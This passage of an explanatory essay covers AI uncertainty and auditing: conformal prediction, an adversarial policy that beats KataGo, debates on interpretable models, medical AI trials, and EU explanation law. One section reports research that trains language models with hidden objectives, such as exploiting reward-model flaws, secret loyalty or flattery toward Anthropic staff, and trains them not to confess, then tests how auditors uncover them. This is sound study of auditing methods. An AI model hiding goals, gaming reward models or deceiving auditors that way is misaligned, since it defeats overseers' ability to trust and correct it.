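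A longer list expresses more doubt. For a clear photograph, the network might give "cat" 95%, and the list would contain only "cat". For a blurred one, it might give "cat" 45%, "fox" 30% and "dog" 22%, and the list would contain all three.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we put all 100 scores in order. It falls within the cut-off if it takes one of the first 90 places, which gives the 90% chance. Ties can only raise that chance.

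*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The guarantee holds even for a useless network, although its lists will be too long to help.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With 99 cases, an engineer who draws an unusual set could easily end up with 87% or 93%. The lists may also be much less reliable for some groups than for others. If 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and its lists are right for 95% of them, the overall figure will still be 90% when the lists are right for only 45% of the children. The hospital can check this by setting aside separate cases for children, but it can't do the same for every possible kind of patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can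 give a useful guarantee of this sort for each kind of case without further assumptions about the data.

### When new cases are different

Conformal prediction depends on new cases resembling the ones the engineer set aside. Suppose the animal photographs set aside all came from daytime cameras, but half of the new ones come from a night camera. If the network gives the correct animal a probability of at least 20% in only half of the night photographs, the lists will include the correct animal for 90% of the day photographs and 50% of the night ones, or 70% overall. The program's stated rate will still be 90%. Its lists may not get longer either, because a network can give a high probability to "cat" when the photograph shows a badly lit fox.

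This is an example of distribution shift. Hogarth's hiring manager faced a similar problem when the local university lowered its standards. An engineer can detect the change by labelling some of the new photographs and checking how often the lists are right. If she knows how the mixture of cases has changed, she can also give more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones, but only if the held-out cases include some night photographs.

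Moon's separate program had this problem. He corrected the models' confidence using TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and then applied the correction to PopQA, from which he had chosen questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 75%, the program let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than if it had let none through. When he made the correction using PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious.

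### A Go program that lost to an amateur

Sometimes the new cases differ because an opponent chose them. KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo, also combines a neural network with search. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) compares the network to a human player's intuition and the search to the lines of play the player imagines.

The researchers trained a second program to do nothing except beat KataGo, using 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. How often it won depended on how many moves KataGo simulated before each turn:

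| Moves simulated per turn | KataGo's strength | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Top European professional | 100% |
| 4,096 | Superhuman | 96% |
| 10 million | Strongly superhuman | 72% |

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) stress that the attacker won by steering the game towards a type of position that KataGo misjudges and that rarely comes up when people play each other, not by playing Go well. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then repeatedly beat superhuman versions of KataGo without help from a computer. The attacker also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without any training against it. That rate is low, but even the best human players would struggle to win 1%.

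KataGo constantly estimates who is winning, but its estimate changed only when the position was already lost, too late to serve as a warning. The estimate comes from the same network that misjudges these positions, and that network learned mainly from games KataGo played against itself. Both sides in those games had the same blind spot, so neither was likely to exploit it, and the network had little chance to learn that its confidence was misplaced. Searching further ahead helps somewhat, as the table shows, but the search uses the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions, so it can overlook the danger too.

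An ordinary calibration test would probably have missed the problem. If such positions appear in one game in 10,000, KataGo's estimates could be completely wrong in all of them and still look excellent on average. An opponent who knows the strategy can produce such a position in almost every game. KataGo lacked what Weinberg calls detectable margins, because nothing in its estimate showed that it had reached the limits of its competence.

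The researchers had found an earlier weakness that depended on how computers score a finished game, and they fixed it with a hand-written rule. The second weakness has been much harder to fix. KataGo's developer added examples of the losing positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from the new attack, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo simulated 65,536 moves per turn. These rates are lower than the original rates, so the extra training probably made KataGo harder to beat. But each new attacker won with a variation on the same strategy, because KataGo had learned to handle the examples better than the general weakness.

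## How can an AI system be audited when its reasons cannot be read?

A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic program, or a bank that uses software to score borrowers, needs to find hidden weaknesses like KataGo's before they hurt anyone. In an audit, an auditor examines a system to decide whether it is safe to rely on for a particular purpose. Researchers disagree about whether the auditor must be able to read the system's reasons or whether testing its answers is enough.

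### Rudin's case for readable models

Many companies leave their model opaque and train a second, simpler model to explain it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She points out that the simpler model can't always agree with the original, because if it did, the company could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one decision in ten.

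An explanation that matches all of a program's predictions may still be false, like a person's rationalisation of a decision. Suppose a program predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again after his release, using only his age and criminal record. In American data both are correlated with race, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. If that model were used as the explanation, a black prisoner would be told that the program predicted his arrest because he is black, although it never used his race.

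Rudin would rather have models that people can read directly. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched records from Broward County in Florida for a short list of rules that would do the same job, and found these:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
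2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The resulting list was about as accurate as COMPAS. It also needs far less typing. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

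A judge can see at a glance that these rules leave out how serious the current charge is, and can take it into account. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A defence lawyer can also object that the rules predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with clean records.

However, COMPAS is a better argument against secrecy than against neural networks, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin says that people could read it if its owner published it. She also says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needs an opaque model, but much of her evidence comes from data in tables, where each column already means something. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another, and her team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data errors this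 revealed. In an X-ray, by contrast, a single pixel means nothing on its own. Nobody would expect to replace an image network with four rules, though Rudin thinks such networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy.

She suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A company might not try very hard to find a good readable model, but a competitor or a university could then embarrass it by publishing a better one.

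### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London replies that doctors have never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Meanwhile, plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they reasoned that this would stop the cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

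London adds that a doctor's judgement about a particular patient is often as opaque as a network's, and harder to test. He thinks regulators should approve an AI system for a specific task once it has proved accurate at it, as they approve a drug for a specific illness.

Breast screening now provides some evidence of the kind he wants. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program scored the mammograms first, and two radiologists usually read only those with high scores. According to results published in 2025, screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

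Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused any harm. But results from 2026 showed that the program's group had no more cancers found between screenings than the other group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial could show this without the radiologists knowing how the program arrived at its scores. It doesn't show whether the program would do as well in another country, or after its developer updates it.

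Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2021 after examining how explanations affect doctors. Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and highlights part of the left lung. The doctor sees a cloudy patch there and assumes that it led to the diagnosis. But she has supplied that reason herself, because the highlighting shows only which area influenced the program, and the relevant feature might have been the edge of the heart. In an example from Rudin, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

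Ghassemi and Rudin agree that explanations added afterwards can give false reassurance about individual decisions. Rudin concludes that we should build models that don't need them, while Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing. Some researchers still defend these explanations, including Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against every opaque program in medicine.

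### The pneumonia model and asthma

Both sides cite a project from the mid-1990s in which American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum.

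Another program was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. Rich Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that it learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought this pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that treatment.

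Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the network had surely learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they chose logistic regression over the network because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that made them look safe.

London thinks the network was right about who would die given the usual care, which is what its data could show. The mistake was using those predictions to decide who could safely stay at home. An auditor could have noticed this without reading any model, by asking how the patients in the data had been treated.

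That is true, but Caruana's account suggests that the rule alerted the team to the problem. Testing the network on more patients from similar hospitals wouldn't have revealed it, because those with asthma would have received intensive care too, and the network's predictions would have looked correct. A trial in which the network decided whom to send home might have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients with asthma in danger.

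Even then, the average could have hidden it. Suppose that 5% of patients have asthma, and that using the network cuts the death rate from 11% to 10% among the others but raises it from 8% to 15% among those with asthma. The overall death rate would still fall, from 10.85% to 10.25%.

Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model from the records of 14,199 of these patients. Its formula is roughly

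risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

with 46 terms for single facts about the patient and 10 for pairs of facts. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. The model scored 0.857 on the measure described above, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a much less readable method called random forests (0.846). Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but now a doctor could set its graph to zero or redraw it.

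The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care too, but say that someone would need to investigate. Even when a model can be read, someone still needs intuition to decide which surprising graphs are mistakes. A doctor who deletes everything that contradicts her expectations may remove a pattern that is both new and correct.

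The pneumonia records are decades old, but hospitals have made the same kind of mistake more recently. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. The program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those chosen from about 18% to 47%. The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's scores with other measures of illness, which supports London's view that much of an audit can be done through good testing.

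### Testing from the outside

Auditors who can't read a system's reasons can still test it in new places, change its inputs, check its predictions against what later happens, and look for shortcuts it relies on. Each method would miss some faults.

An auditor can start by testing the system at a new hospital. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It scored 0.63 on the measure used for the pneumonia programs, where guessing gives 0.5, while its developer had reported at least 0.76. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. But a new hospital will reveal a fault only if it differs from the old one in whatever caused the fault. If every hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, testing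 at more hospitals won't expose the asthma problem.

Checking subgroups would be a better way to find harm to patients with asthma, provided the hospital recorded who has it. But this works less well for small groups. If a program makes no mistakes on 20 patients with a rare condition, its true error rate for that condition could easily still be 10%.

To find out whether a particular fact affects a decision, an auditor can submit the same case twice and change only that fact. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method on employers by sending them made-up CVs with randomly assigned names. Applicants with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically black names. The researchers didn't need to ask the employers for their reasons, which might have been rationalisations.

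An auditor who changes one fact at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone who has either a low income or a recent change of address. If an applicant has both, changing only one won't reverse the refusal, and the auditor might conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no facts can be combined in more than a billion ways. A program may also use one fact in place of another. If it has learned to treat applicants from certain postcodes badly, and most people who live there are black, changing an applicant's recorded race won't reveal the effect on black applicants.

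Following up predictions after a system goes into use can reveal changes that no earlier test could have covered, such as new equipment or a new disease. By then, though, the system may already have harmed some people. The system's own decisions also affect what the auditor can see. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random, but a hospital can't send high-risk patients home to test a prediction.

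Shortcuts are cues that predict the right answer in the data but are unrelated to the reason for it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that looked for pneumonia in X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one New York hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another institution did. A program could therefore score 0.86 on the two sets combined just by identifying where each X-ray came from. Rudin describes how the network picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. Hospitals are likely to use these machines for patients too ill to leave their beds.

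An auditor can test for this by covering up the word and seeing whether the answers change, but only after suspecting it. Rudin accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have drawn attention to this shortcut. Such explanations may therefore help auditors decide what to test, even if a doctor shouldn't rely on them for a diagnosis.

### Finding secrets that researchers have planted

Auditing a language model is harder, because people can ask it almost anything and it may have been trained to hide what the auditor is looking for. Researchers need models whose faults they already know to test whether audits work.

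For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers wrote fake documents about some fifty invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting most of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal such a goal.

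Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, the fastest in about 90 minutes. Their methods included studying the model's internal features, provoking odd behaviour and searching the training data, where they found the fake documents. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed.

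The one team's failure suggests, but only weakly, that an auditor needs more access than a customer has. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which it needed more. The successful teams could also find documents that spelled out the flaws, and there may be no such documents when a goal arises by accident in training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess, and the most effective method reduced confessions to about 1% or 2% of direct questions. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. This is a lenient test, because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten suspicions was correct.

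Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It did best, at just over 50%, with tools that had another model write varied prompts for it to try. Tools that examine the network's internals gave mixed results. The best of them raised the agent's success from 0% to 88% on some of the models that opposed AI regulation, but its output was often too vague to help.

One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentioned working for Anthropic would have seen nothing unusual. The agent found this behaviour with a tool that had the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom were Anthropic researchers.

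Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. The agent often gave up on a useful tool after five or ten tries, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and mistook it for a normal quirk. Auditors of opaque systems evidently need judgement of their own, because an audit can fail even when they have the evidence.

### Do people doubt the right answers?

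Many organisations rely on a person to catch the mistakes an audit misses. This works only if that person doubts the wrong answers more than the right ones. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

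Explanations did not clearly help people to spot bad advice in an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with severe breathing problems. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good program improved this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. A deliberately biased program, which might diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Highlighting should have exposed the bias, because it marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the biased program's results with and without highlighting could easily be due to chance.

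A readable model doesn't guarantee that people will doubt it when they should, either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. People who could see how the formula worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat, perhaps because they had too many numbers to look at. Rudin could reply that she wants experts to examine a model before anyone uses it, which is a different task from catching its errors one at a time.

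Explanations seem to help most when they make an answer easier to check. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people were less likely to accept a program's wrong answers if its explanation saved them a lot of work in checking. A program that warns of a dangerous combination of drugs can name the two prescriptions for a pharmacist to look up, whereas a patch of colour on an X-ray gives a doctor nothing to look up. A formal proof is the extreme case, since it can be checked without trusting the program that produced it.

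Adding a person can also make a good system worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the program and to hurt when the program was better.

A hospital could find out which applies to its own staff by testing them along with the program. Airport security services already do something like this when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and record how many the screeners notice. If a hospital included some wrong answers in a safe exercise and the radiologists accepted most of them, it would know their approval wasn't much of a safeguard.

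### A right to an explanation

A person who has been refused a loan or a job can't test the program responsible, but European law gives her some right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified part of this right in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that she was refused despite having a good credit score.

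The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, sets out what this means:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
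- Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- If the company says that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate. The words "actually applied" partly resolve this, since they seem to rule out an explanation from a second model that reaches the same results by different means. A company that uses a neural network may struggle to comply, because even specialists can explain only part of what such a network does.

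It is easier to calculate how different data would have changed an AI system's result than to read its reasons. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €1,000 less debt. This is useful if she wants to apply again, but it doesn't show whether debt was a sensible reason for refusing her. Another change, such as a slightly higher income, might also have worked.

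The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Three of its articles bear directly on opaque systems:

| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
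| 14 | Providers must design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it, and can remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Organisations using it must explain its role in a decision that seriously affects someone, and the main elements of that decision, if the person asks | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier date for Articles 13 and 14 covers systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Both articles were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them this summer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason.

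The evidence on radiologists and clinicians suggests that Article 14 will be hard to satisfy in substance. A company can easily provide an override button and a warning against trusting the system too much, but neither ensures that people press the button at the right time.

Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output. Lawmakers didn't postpone it, and it has applied since August under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether someone refused a loan today could already rely on Article 86. If the decision was fully automated, they can use the GDPR in the meantime.
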